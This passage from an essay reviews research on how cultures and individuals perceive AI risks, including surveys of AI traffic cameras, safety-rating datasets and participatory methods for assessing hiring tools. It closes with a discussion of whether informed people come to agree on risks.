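| Conventional cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Acceptance of conventional cameras was nearly the same in China, Europe and the United States. Adding AI made almost no difference to acceptance in China, but lowered it by about 0.9 points in Europe and 1.1 in the United States. Chinese respondents accepted both AI versions much more than European and American respondents did.

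Yet every region liked public shaming least. This gives some support to the universalist view, especially since it includes respondents in China, which has tried public shaming. But people can rank the three systems similarly and still disagree about which of them a city should install. Chinese respondents rated public shaming only 0.27 points below AI cameras without it, and the gap with conventional cameras was not statistically significant. Their average rating for public shaming was 4.77, above the scale's midpoint of 4, so on the whole they accepted it, and did so more readily than Europeans accepted AI cameras without it.

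Wang and colleagues also report effect sizes using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| China compared with | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perceived risk of AI cameras | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Lower perceived risk of public shaming | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Higher acceptance of AI cameras | 1.04 | 1.30 |
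| Higher acceptance of public shaming | 1.76 | 1.58 |

Within China, by contrast, the difference in acceptance between AI cameras with and without public shaming was only 0.28.

The effect sizes, unlike the gaps in points, probably exaggerate the differences between regions. For one comparison, the paper reports a d of 0.51 and a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would produce such a gap. With 200 people in each region, a d of 0.51 calculated in the usual way would put that probability below 0.00001. The researchers seem to have divided the gap by the variation within each person's ratings, which leaves out lasting differences between people.

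People in the same region also disagreed a great deal. Region explained about 4% of the differences between people in their average perceived risk, and 12% in their average acceptance. (The shares would be higher for the AI versions alone, because these averages include conventional cameras.)

Chinese respondents' greater acceptance of AI cameras may reflect different beliefs about the cameras rather than less concern for privacy. They rated the cameras as more capable of making roads safer, at 5.03 against 4.18 in Europe and 4.08 in the United States, and were more likely to say they knew what data the system collected and who was responsible for it. Someone who thinks a camera prevents accidents has a reason to accept it even if they care about privacy as much as anyone else. Wang and colleagues suggest that familiarity may matter too, since AI is a common part of daily life in China, but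 they didn't test this.

The sample also limits conclusions about whole populations. The researchers recruited people through online platforms and by having participants pass the survey on. They offered it only in English and Chinese, which excluded Europeans who read neither. The third system combined face recognition, personal details and a public screen, so the results don't show which of these features people disliked.

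### Ratings of AI images and requests

Much of the older debate about culture and AI drew on the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers have since collected ratings of AI-generated images and of requests that people might send to AI systems.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset from 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups, combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images for harm.

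Agreement between raters was low, at 0.24 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But the groups differed only slightly. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between people in the same group.

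The groups' ratings were closer when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image. The probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters, and from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men. This hints that the groups differ more in their own reactions than in their beliefs about how people in general react.

Small average differences between groups can still change which images are flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks by panels of five raters. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 (about one in 17) that a panel drawn from everyone else would pass.

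Disagreement is higher in DIVE than it would be for ordinary AI images, because the researchers deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had split evenly. DIVE also provides little evidence about differences between countries, because nearly all the raters lived in Britain or the United States, though many were born elsewhere.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied requests instead of images. They had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To give the numbers a common meaning, they used a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as an example of 100.

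Features of the prompts, such as the harmful actions they involved, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. Prompts about child harm, self-harm and crime tended to get higher ratings, roughly as a universalist would predict.

Individual differences may still matter, because a list of traits describes a person only crudely. Two women of the same age, income and politics can react very differently to a question about self-harm. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, where people have more room to disagree.

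People who had encountered more abuse online rated the prompts as more harmful, and this experience was one of the strongest predictors of the ratings. They may have learned from the abuse to notice danger, or people who are quick to notice harm may also be more likely to remember and report abuse. The study's demographic traits didn't include country, so it can't show whether the pattern holds across countries.

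### How much variation comes from culture

In June 2026, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo published a more direct test, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched for safety datasets that record both the demographics and the country of each rater, and found only eight. Four, including DIVE, cover AI images or conversations with chatbots. The other four cover text or topics that people might find offensive or upsetting.

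The researchers sorted raters into "cultural zones" using a map that groups countries mainly by how their residents answered the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and political participation.

A rater's zone helped predict their ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where they had it, ethnicity. But on average, zones explained only about 5% of the differences between raters in how harmful they found things overall. In DIVE, zones added nothing once the model included demographics.

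The variance estimates in the paper make it possible to work out a fuller breakdown for three of the datasets:

| What people rated | Due to the content | Due to a rater's general tendency to see harm | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images in DIVE | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| Possibly offensive texts, with raters in 21 countries | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Kinds of harmful content, with raters in 8 countries | 12% | 34% | 54% |

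Cultural zone accounts for only about 1% of the total variation in each case, so knowing who gave a rating is far more informative than knowing that person's zone.

But the 1% understates the influence of culture, because it reflects only whether people from one zone see more harm *in general*. Suppose one group finds insults to religion harmful and insults to gay people harmless, and another has the opposite reactions. If both groups rate equal numbers of each, their average ratings will be the same. The model would estimate the effect of culture as zero, although the groups disagree about every item. It would count their disagreement under "everything else", together with individual reactions and careless answers.

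Some items in these datasets do divide people in this way. None of the 8 raters from secular, self-expressive countries objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but all 5 from traditional, self-expressive countries did. When a post praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular countries with stronger survival values.

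To count such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants. They called an item culturally sensitive if there was a probability above 0.5 that most people in exactly one quadrant would find it unsafe. About 10% of items met this standard. The share fell to 3.4% with a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

Some of the 10% is probably due to chance. Suppose people in two quadrants are evenly split on an item, so there is no cultural difference, and three people from each quadrant rate it, the minimum the method allows. The six people can vote in 64 equally likely ways, and 14 of these (22%) would wrongly make the item count as culturally sensitive. This false alarm rate is lower for items on which most people agree, but a few votes still can't establish that two cultures disagree. Researchers could estimate how much of the 10% is due to chance by shuffling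 the raters' countries at random and counting again.

The share of variation due to content also depends on which items researchers choose. Suppose ratings of any one item have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. If the items are similar and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, content explains 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%, of the variation. If the items range from weather questions to bomb-making and their averages have a standard deviation of 3, content explains 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The same people could produce both results. The 22% for DIVE is therefore partly a result of choosing images that people were likely to disagree about.

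This evidence suggests that a person's country does not largely determine what they consider harmful. Culture seems to matter most for particular subjects, such as religion and sexuality. A company that tests a chatbot in only one country could miss problems with those subjects even if its raters' average scores matched the rest of the world's.

### Four groups of Americans

People in one country can also disagree about the risks of AI as a whole. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* uses a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, with 5,255 American adults in the analysis. It asked how concerned they were about six dangers: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. It also asked about their trust in AI, their excitement about it and their views on regulation. A statistical model then sorted people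 with similar answers into four groups:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with the most trust and excitement |

Demographics and politics, including age, race, income and party, did little to predict who belonged to which group. A measure of how much they improved the predictions was 0.025, where 0 means no improvement. Still, men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and Black respondents had 40% higher odds than White respondents of being in Extreme Alarm.

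National averages hide this variety. Scoring the four groups 5, 4, 3 and 2 gives an American average of about 3.9. In a country where Extreme Alarm and Moderate Skeptics swapped sizes, the average would be about 3.7. A newspaper might report that the second country was more relaxed about AI, although it contained the same four groups. Alarmed people in the two countries would have more similar views on AI than alarmed and sceptical Americans would.

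The cultural theory of risk predicts that any large society will contain several worldviews, so disagreement within a country is consistent with the theory. Such disagreement does make it hard to defend the idea of a single "American" or "Chinese" attitude to AI.

The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The statistical fit kept improving as the researchers added groups, up to the maximum of seven they tried. They rejected a five-group version because one group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. The three largest groups also match three neighbouring labels on the answer scale, so some people may be in different groups because they use "very" and "extremely" differently. But the groups can't be entirely an effect of wording, because they also differed on questions with other answer options. For instance, about 79% of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important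 decisions, compared with 46% of Moderate Skeptics.

### Scales, samples and nationality

Differences in how people use rating scales are a bigger problem when comparing countries. In the traffic survey, Chinese respondents rated the risk and acceptability of conventional cameras much as everyone else did, so they can't simply have preferred high numbers. But they may have been more inclined to give similar answers to every question. Their average transparency ratings for the three kinds of surveillance were nearly the same, at 5.02, 5.07 and 5.05.

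Careless answers could produce such a pattern. Suppose everybody in two regions would give conventional cameras a 5 and public shaming a 3 if they paid attention. Everyone in the first region pays attention, so the average rating is 2 points lower for shaming than for cameras. In the second region, 40% of respondents tick 5 throughout to finish quickly, so the difference is only 1.2 points. The second region looks more tolerant of shaming, although its people have the same opinions. Wang and colleagues removed 76 responses that took less than two and a half minutes, which should have excluded the most careless ones. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise a practice that their own authorities had used.

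The people who rate AI content for researchers are often unrepresentative too. Many work on paid online platforms, so they're probably more comfortable with technology than other people in their countries. In one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, and even a careful statistical model can't recover the opinions of people who were not sampled.

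Even if a survey sampled each country perfectly, countries would be a poor substitute for cultures. The map that Saakyan and colleagues used places the Philippines in the same zone as Guatemala. Their four quadrants are even coarser and can group countries from the Confucian zone with those of Orthodox Europe. An average for India would combine Dalits and members of privileged castes, who may have very different reasons to worry about a hiring program.

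The results can also depend on which country researchers assign to a person. When Saakyan and colleagues sorted DIVE's raters by country of birth, cultural zones significantly improved the model's predictions before it included demographics. The improvement was not significant when they sorted raters by nationality. They suggest that country of birth may be a better sign of someone's upbringing. But a woman who left Nigeria for London at the age of two would still count as Nigerian by birth, whatever values she grew up with.

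These surveys measure perceived risk, not how dangerous AI is. Chinese respondents may perceive less risk in AI cameras because the cameras leak less data or cause fewer false accusations in China, or because people there have heard less about such failures. To find out, researchers would have to count the leaks and false accusations in each country.

### Separating values from beliefs and experience

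Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish several reasons why people give different safety ratings. Some misunderstand the task, for example by judging a user's request instead of the chatbot's reply. Others interpret vague instructions differently. A rule against "offensive language" may leave unclear whether a history lesson can quote it. Some people disagree about what is harmful even when they understand the task and the rules.

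The researchers train a simple model on each person's ratings to learn which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, lead that person to call it unsafe. The model can show that two people react differently to weapons, but not why. One of them may care more about safety, believe that shootings are more common, or have survived one.

A better study would find out what people believe, give them the same facts, and then have them make choices instead of rating things on a scale. For the roadside screens, it could work like this:

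1. Researchers draw random samples in several countries, large enough to compare groups within each country as well as the countries themselves.
2. They ask people to estimate how many injuries the screens prevent each year, how many innocent people the screens show by mistake, and what happens to those people afterwards.
3. They give everyone figures for all of this, vary the figures at random, and check whether people understood and believed them.
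4. They ask people to choose between specific systems. One might prevent 12 injuries and wrongly shame 16 people, while another prevents 8 injuries and wrongly shames 4. Someone who prefers the first must think that preventing 4 more injuries is worth wrongly shaming 12 more people.

The choices reveal people's severity weights without relying on what they mean by "very risky". They also make it possible to distinguish a difference in values from a difference in beliefs. Suppose residents of two cities support the screens if the injuries prevented outweigh the wrongful shaming:

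| | City A | City B, if its values are the same | City B, if its values differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries residents think the screens prevent | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| People they think the screens wrongly shame | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Harm of one wrongful shaming, compared with an injury | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Net benefit, given these beliefs | 15 | −15 | −35 |
| Net benefit after learning that the true figures are 12 and 16 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

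An ordinary opinion poll would find that City A supports the screens and City B opposes them, whichever column describes City B. Once everyone learned the same figures, the disagreement would disappear if the cities differed only in their beliefs, but would remain if they also differed in their values.

Comparisons of how cultures judge an AI's mistake have to include what happens to the victims, because the same mistake does more harm in a city where people lose their jobs over it than in one where they get an apology. Researchers would need to describe a case with identical consequences, or measure the difference in consequences and allow for it.

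Trust is harder to control, because people who have seen officials lie about surveillance may not believe the figures and would then keep choosing based on their own estimates. Asking participants afterwards what they really expect would help identify those who didn't believe the figures, though some might not answer honestly.

Experience is the hardest to separate, because it can change both beliefs and values. A man whose brother was wrongly accused may overestimate how common mistakes are, which accurate figures could correct. He may also have come to think that each mistake is worse, and figures wouldn't change that. A single survey can't show whether he thought so before the accusation. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, ideally in a country that installed the screens in some randomly chosen cities a few years before the others. If residents of the early cities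 became more willing to accept wrongful shaming, while their estimates of its frequency and consequences stayed the same, experience would have changed their values.

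## Whether participation finds risks that experts miss

Most of those surveys asked people to judge dangers that researchers had already chosen. People may also know about dangers that the researchers left out. A rejected job applicant might have noticed a problem with a hiring program that its developer missed. If this happens often, an assessment that leaves applicants out is less accurate as well as less democratic.

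Several recent studies offer evidence on whether participation finds risks that experts miss. The moral case for participation doesn't depend on the answer, since people could have a right to a say even if they have nothing new to report.

### One hiring tool, six steps

Most methods look for risk points, the places in a system's design or use where someone could be harmed, and most follow roughly the same steps. The example here is again the imaginary rail operator, which wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. The details and scores are invented.

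The assessors first describe how the tool is used. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing threats to human rights, advises them to record the system's purpose and setting, how much people intervene, what data it uses, and whether anyone has already checked it for bias. The tool learned from the records of past controllers. It ranks 400 applicants, and recruiters usually read only the top 20.

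Then the assessors list the stakeholders, meaning anyone who builds, uses, decides about or is affected by the tool. The vendor, the recruiters and the applicants are obvious. To find others, the assessors can ask each stakeholder who else the tool affects. A recruiter might mention the current controllers, who will have to work with the new ones, and a controller might mention the passengers. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) separates active stakeholders, who build or run a system, from passive ones, who are only affected by its results. Passive stakeholders are easier to forget because they don't come to project meetings.

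The third step is to write scenarios, since few people can say much about "representation bias" (training data that leave out part of the population) in the abstract. A scenario might describe Amina, who has dispatched ambulances for nine years and applies to become a railway controller. Nearly all past controllers came from other railway jobs, so the tool ranks her 212th. Nobody reads her application, and she gets a standard rejection.

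The assessors show the scenario to different people and ask what harm could follow. An applicant might say that Amina has lost a job and will never learn why. A current controller might add that ambulance dispatchers are good in a crisis, so the operator is turning away people it will need when one happens. A screen reader user might point out that the online application form logs out anyone who takes more than 20 minutes. No test of the ranking model would reveal this last risk, because it comes from the form.

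The next step is to rank the harms. In the Council of Europe's method, the ranking depends on how serious each harm is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it can be reversed, and how probable it is. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used a weighted average of scores from 1 to 5 to help choose which harms to study. Severity made up 40% of the total, and plausibility, magnitude and how much the harm falls on vulnerable people made up 20% each.

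| Harm | Severity | Plausibility | Magnitude | Falls on vulnerable people | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads applications from good outsiders | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A badly chosen controller mishandles an emergency | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Recruiters get worse at judging applications | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The unread applications rank first. The emergency would rank first if severity made up more than about 45% of the score and the other three items shared the rest equally. The emergency also keeps most of its score despite being very implausible, which it would not under the expected-harm formula.

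Finally, the assessors decide who should do what. Barnett and colleagues call these assignments stakeholder-action pairs. The operator could have recruiters read 20 randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off in every round. The vendor could test the tool on applicants from outside the railway, and the union could track how many such applicants get jobs. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives similar examples for a biased recruitment system, such as adjusting the algorithm or adding human control.

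### What different methods ask of people

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, based its HUDERIA method on a proposal from The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The Institute submitted the proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, in September 2021, and the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. Its four parts are an analysis of the context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Its use is voluntary, and organisations can change the order of the parts or use only some of them.

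In a 2022 outline, the Council of Europe required stakeholder engagement only for systems that an earlier stage had found likely to pose significant risks. This saves a lot of work on harmless systems, but it lets a project team decide how risky a system is before asking the people it affects. If nobody on the rail operator's team uses a screen reader, the team might rate the tool as low-risk and never meet the person who would have mentioned the form. The outline also described the basic aim of engagement as improving the quality of the assessment. Engagement can do this only if the people consulted know something useful.

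Z-Inspection relies more on specialists. A team that might include doctors, lawyers, engineers and philosophers works through scenarios with the people who build and use a system, then compares the problems it finds with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. One team used it to assess a Danish program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

In a crowd audit, many ordinary users, who don't need to know how a system works, try it and report results that trouble them. For the rail operator, volunteers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's previous industry and compare the rankings.

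The newest of these methods starts from past failures. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products. Their program describes a new product by features such as its technology, setting and users, then shows the five incidents that best match it in features and wording. A language model describes how each failure could happen again and suggests ways to prevent it. For a digital wallet, the program recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot could see other people's private conversations. A wallet and a chatbot have little in common, but both store things that people want to keep private.

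| Method | What it asks of people | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | A mixed team studies the system and consults affected people where appropriate | An assessment of threats to rights and a plan to reduce them |
| Z-Inspection | Specialists discuss scenarios with developers and users | Ethical problems and recommendations |
| Crowd audit | Users try the system and report what troubles them | Examples of failures that others can check |
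| ECHO | People read a scenario and pick up to two harms from a list | A table of harms for each stakeholder and cause |
| Barnett and colleagues' scenarios | People read about a harm and propose who should act | A ranked list of actions and responsible parties |
| RiskLens | People describe a product and judge whether past incidents apply to it | Ranked incidents, scenarios and possible fixes |

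HUDERIA's consultations and crowd audits let people raise a harm that nobody has suggested to them. ECHO and the scenario study supply the harms in advance, so the answers are easy to count but participants can't add to the list. RiskLens can find only failures that have already happened and reached a public database. A harm like Amina's may never reach one, because she doesn't know that a program ranked her.

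### What students said about a hiring tool

Tantalaki and colleagues tried ECHO on disease diagnosis and hiring. They asked GPT-4 for a list of stakeholders and cut it to four for each subject. For hiring, these were the applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. They then wrote scenarios for five ways an AI system can go wrong, such as being tested on the wrong people.

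The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly aged 18 to 25 and studying computer science or related subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two scenarios, which gave about 16 responses per scenario. ChatGPT-4 also answered every question, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The most common choices for two of the hiring problems were:

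| Who could be harmed | Training data leave out some groups | Developer tests the tool on unrepresentative applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Lost opportunity (58%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Marginalised applicants as a group | Stereotyping (47%) | Treating social categories as fixed (56%) |
| Developer | Lost opportunity, alienation and worse wellbeing (41% each) | Extra work (47%) |
| Company | Lost opportunity (68%) | Lost opportunity (61%) |

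The same fault can therefore suggest different harms depending on whose position people imagine. For the company, for instance, the lost opportunity is the good candidate it fails to hire. A team that thought only about applicants would have filled in only half of this table. But the students were mostly imagining these positions. Although many have probably applied for jobs, few have run a recruitment department.

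ECHO also picks out harms that people chose unusually often for a particular fault, but these results are weak. In the hiring scenario about unrepresentative data, it highlights "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer, which only 12%, or about two people, chose. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that some participants chose violence when the scenario contained none.

Chance could explain many of the other highlighted results too. The researchers looked for unusually popular choices among 205 combinations of fault and harm, using a threshold that about 5% of combinations would pass if the faults made no difference. Chance alone would then produce about 10 findings, and they report 23. They call the analysis exploratory and recommend larger samples and a correction for testing so many combinations.

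### Whether participants named anything new

Experts probably overlook some risks. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 papers from a leading AI conference that had begun to require statements about possible harm. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments. Others assumed that only malicious users cause harm, or said that theoretical work like theirs was exempt. The papers often did not mention vulnerable people.

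This shows that researchers writing about their own work can be poor at finding its risks. It isn't evidence that lay people would have done better, because nobody asked them. Other experts, with no paper to promote, might have noticed the people who were left out just as easily.

In the scenario study, Barnett and colleagues did ask lay people, but about solutions rather than risks. They gave 40 Americans stories about ten harms that AI could do through the news media, including addiction, unemployment and fake news. Each person read three stories and proposed four stakeholder-action pairs for each. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that no policy could carry out, which left 228 pairs involving 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action.

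Participants assigned a combined 74% of the responsibility to government, technology companies and news publishers. They gave schools 9%, mostly for teaching people to judge what they read, and brought in unions and employers to deal with unemployment. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, so someone who started from it might not have thought of including unions.

Another 86 people then rated the proposals. Government had been the most popular choice in the first survey, but accounted for only 10% of the top-priority proposals, behind publishers, technology companies and schools. The proposal that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation programs on their data had come up only once, but it scored 6.24 out of 7 for agreement, against an average of 5.65. Counting how often people mention an idea can therefore be a bad way to judge it, and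 the same may be true of risks.

Participants in the RiskLens study came closer to identifying a risk. The 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, each assessed a product in a session of up to two hours. They complained that the program ignored which country a product was for, whether vulnerable people would use it, and what safeguards it already had. Tang and colleagues used such comments to add 13 features to the original eight.

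The program had not included these features, but experts already knew about them. HUDERIA's guidance for assessors already includes considering vulnerable groups and the legal environment. The study is better evidence that users can find gaps in a particular tool than that they know of dangers missing from every expert list.

It is also unclear how much the additions helped. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each recommended incident with one chosen only for similar wording. It picked the program's choice in 86.2% of comparisons before the additions and 91.4% afterwards. But they had also changed GPT-4o's instructions to reflect what participants cared about, so the rise can't be attributed to the new features alone. GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the program. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the original comparisons, and their judgements matched GPT-4o's 86%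 of the time.

### Real harms and false alarms

A risk that appears only on the participants' list could be a real danger that experts overlooked, a mistake, or a danger that experts listed in different words. For example, "The computer won't know what I'm like" may mean much the same as "the model relies on poor proxies for ability", but a researcher who compared the two lists word for word would count the first as a risk that experts had missed.

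Twitter's picture-cropping tool is a clearer case of users finding a real problem that experts had missed. In 2020, users posted images suggesting that the tool tended to keep white faces rather than black ones when it cropped a picture, and anyone could repeat their test. Twitter had checked the tool for bias before releasing it and said it had found none. After the complaints, the company tested again, measured a modest bias toward white faces, and largely stopped cropping pictures this way.

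One success doesn't show how often crowds find risks that experts miss. Crowds also post many suspicions that turn out to be wrong, and those rarely become famous. Anyone evaluating crowd audits would have to count these false alarms as well as the successes.

Applicants may also consider it degrading for a program to rank them, even if the vendor's experts don't consider it degrading. If both groups expect the same events, they disagree only about how serious those events are, and the experts haven't failed to predict anything.

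### Brainstorming with simulated stakeholders

Finding real stakeholders takes time, so some researchers have tried simulating them. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) gave AI agents the roles of people affected by companion chatbots. They began with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and asked the model playing each one who else mattered. The answers added further roles, including a parent and a clinical pharmacist.

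The researchers connected the agents in a network, so that each agent saw the risks its neighbours had named before adding its own. In a small-world network, most connections are within clusters of similar roles, and a few run between clusters. The program can favour risks from agents that link clusters, which it identifies by measuring how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. In the rail example, a union representative who deals with both recruiters and controllers would score higher than an engineer who talks only to other engineers.

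Zhou and colleagues compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners, all users of companion chatbots, had come up with from scratch in workshops. Favouring the linking agents gave an average novelty score of 3.48 out of 5, about 1.1 points higher than a single model and 0.5 higher than a group of agents without a network.

The novelty scores don't show that the agents found anything the practitioners had missed. Five experts rated the risks the practitioners had identified, and the researchers scored the AI systems' outputs only when they matched one of those risks. A risk that an agent raised but no practitioner did would have received no score. "Novel" here also means surprising to the raters. The parent agent got the maximum novelty score for warning that people might rely too much on a chatbot and neglect their social lives, though the paper mentions that earlier research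 had already described this risk.

The AI agents' outputs matched 108 (44%) of the risks that 45 practitioners named in workshops lasting less than two hours. An organisation that relied on these agents alone would have missed the other 136, though some of those may be trivial or implausible.

Agents may still help people think. In a second study, 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams began with a list of risks from the practitioners and six with an equally long list from the agents. Every team then asked repeatedly what each risk might lead to.

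| Average per team | Started with practitioners' risks | Started with agents' risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-level consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-level consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the agents' list named 35% more risks, and all of the increase came from indirect consequences. They named more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 per team, compared with 2.4) and slightly fewer privacy and security harms. The starting list may have steered them, since people who begin with a risk about society will probably think of more like it.

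With so few teams, one enthusiastic group could account for much of the difference. If one of the six had named 45 risks and the others about 16 each, the average would be about the same. The study also counted risks without checking whether they were likely or serious, and a chain of consequences tends to become less probable with each added step.

The evidence supports using simulated stakeholders to prepare for a meeting with real ones, but not to replace it, and Zhou and colleagues don't suggest replacing it. They warn that agents can caricature marginalised people, and that nobody should give an auditor or regulator simulated answers as evidence of what stakeholders think. A model playing a disabled applicant can suggest that online forms cause trouble, but its answers can't reliably include the fact that a particular operator's form logs people out after 20 minutes unless somebody supplies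 that information.

### Cost, recruitment and samples

Surveys cost little, although companies often object that participation is too expensive. Barnett and colleagues paid each person $4.50 in the first survey and $3.25 in the second, or about $460 for all 126 people. Staff time would cost much more, but still little compared with a hiring system for 20 regions. The objection is stronger for long workshops with people who need interpreters, childcare or travel, which are expensive. An organisation could reserve those workshops for systems that can do serious harm, as long as it consults at least a few affected people before deciding which systems those are.

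Recruitment is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues say that many organisations can't assemble a representative group of users, regulators and marginalised people. The rail operator has the addresses of everyone it rejected, but those who hope to apply again may not want to criticise it. A union or job centre could run the sessions and pass on the comments without names.

The samples so far are narrow. ECHO relied on students, RiskLens on people who already knew about AI, and Barnett and colleagues on paid survey-takers in the United States. This matters less for discovering risks than for ranking them. The operator needs only one person who has run into the problem with the application form to discover it, but to rank that problem against others, it needs a sample that isn't mostly people for whom the form works.

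A small sample can also miss rare knowledge. In Barnett and colleagues' first survey, about 12 people considered each harm. If one person in 50 would think of a particular idea, there is a 78% chance that none of the 12 will. It would take about 150 randomly chosen people to cut that chance to 5%. Recruiting people with relevant experience takes far fewer participants. If one in four screen-reader users would mention the form, 11 of them would be enough.

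### When an organisation ignores the findings

A company can run an excellent workshop and then do nothing about the risks it finds, partly because of timing. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but slow and expensive to change once they are clear. The rail operator should hold its sessions before it signs a contract. It could also publish a reply to every risk, saying what it will change or why it won't change anything.

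It is sometimes right to ignore a suggestion. Barnett and colleagues found some of their participants' ideas impractical, such as hiring more fact-checkers. Others were dangerous, such as letting governments punish people for sharing false information. But researchers can also lose findings before any company sees them. The study's first filter removed proposals that families should look after one another, because these didn't fit a policy.

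### The missing test

None of these studies checked whether the risks participants named actually happened. Tang and colleagues came closest by testing their program on 150 products from a later period than its training data. GPT-4o rated its recommendations above the simpler method's for 128 of them. This shows the program still found incidents that looked relevant, but nobody tracked the products to see what went wrong with them.

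A proper test could use several hiring tools. For each one, a panel of experts and a panel of applicants, recruiters and other affected people would separately list specific risks. Independent investigators, who don't know which panel named which risk, would then look for every one of them over the next two years. They would have to inspect the systems and interview rejected applicants, because official complaints would miss people like Amina. The results might look like this:

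| | Named only by experts | Named only by affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 20 | 30 |
| Risks that occurred | 8 | 9 |
| Share that occurred | 40% | 30% |

In this invented case, the experts' predictions came true more often, but the affected people predicted nine harms that the experts missed. Whether those nine were worth 21 false alarms depends on how severe they were and how much work it took to check the false alarms. The investigators would also have to record the severity of each harm, because otherwise a panel could do well by predicting minor ones, such as annoyance among applicants.

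Prevention complicates the test, because if the operator fixes its application form after a warning, the harm never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. Leaving serious faults in place for an experiment would be wrong, so researchers could use tools launched several years ago whose failures have since been documented. The panels would see only what people knew at the launch, and anyone who remembered the outcome would have to drop out. Simulated stakeholders would be hard to include, because their models' training data may include reports of the failures.

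The test would also need a second panel of experts with as many people and hours as the affected group. Suppose this panel independently named seven of the nine harms that the first experts had missed. Most of the benefit would then have come from more people looking for longer, and only the other two harms would suggest that affected people had noticed something experts tend to miss.

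## Whether informed people come to agree on risks

Experts and affected people could pool every risk they know of and still disagree about what to do. Organisers of public consultations often hope that good information will narrow this gap, which can mean several things. Suppose a hospital spends a day teaching 20 patients and nurses about a chatbot that decides who sees a doctor first. They might learn how often it makes mistakes, change their minds about using it, or end the day closer to agreement. Or they might stay just as divided but accept the hospital's decision because it gave them a fair hearing.

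Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if all 20 become 10 points more favourable to the chatbot, they have all changed their minds, but their views are as far apart as before.

### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

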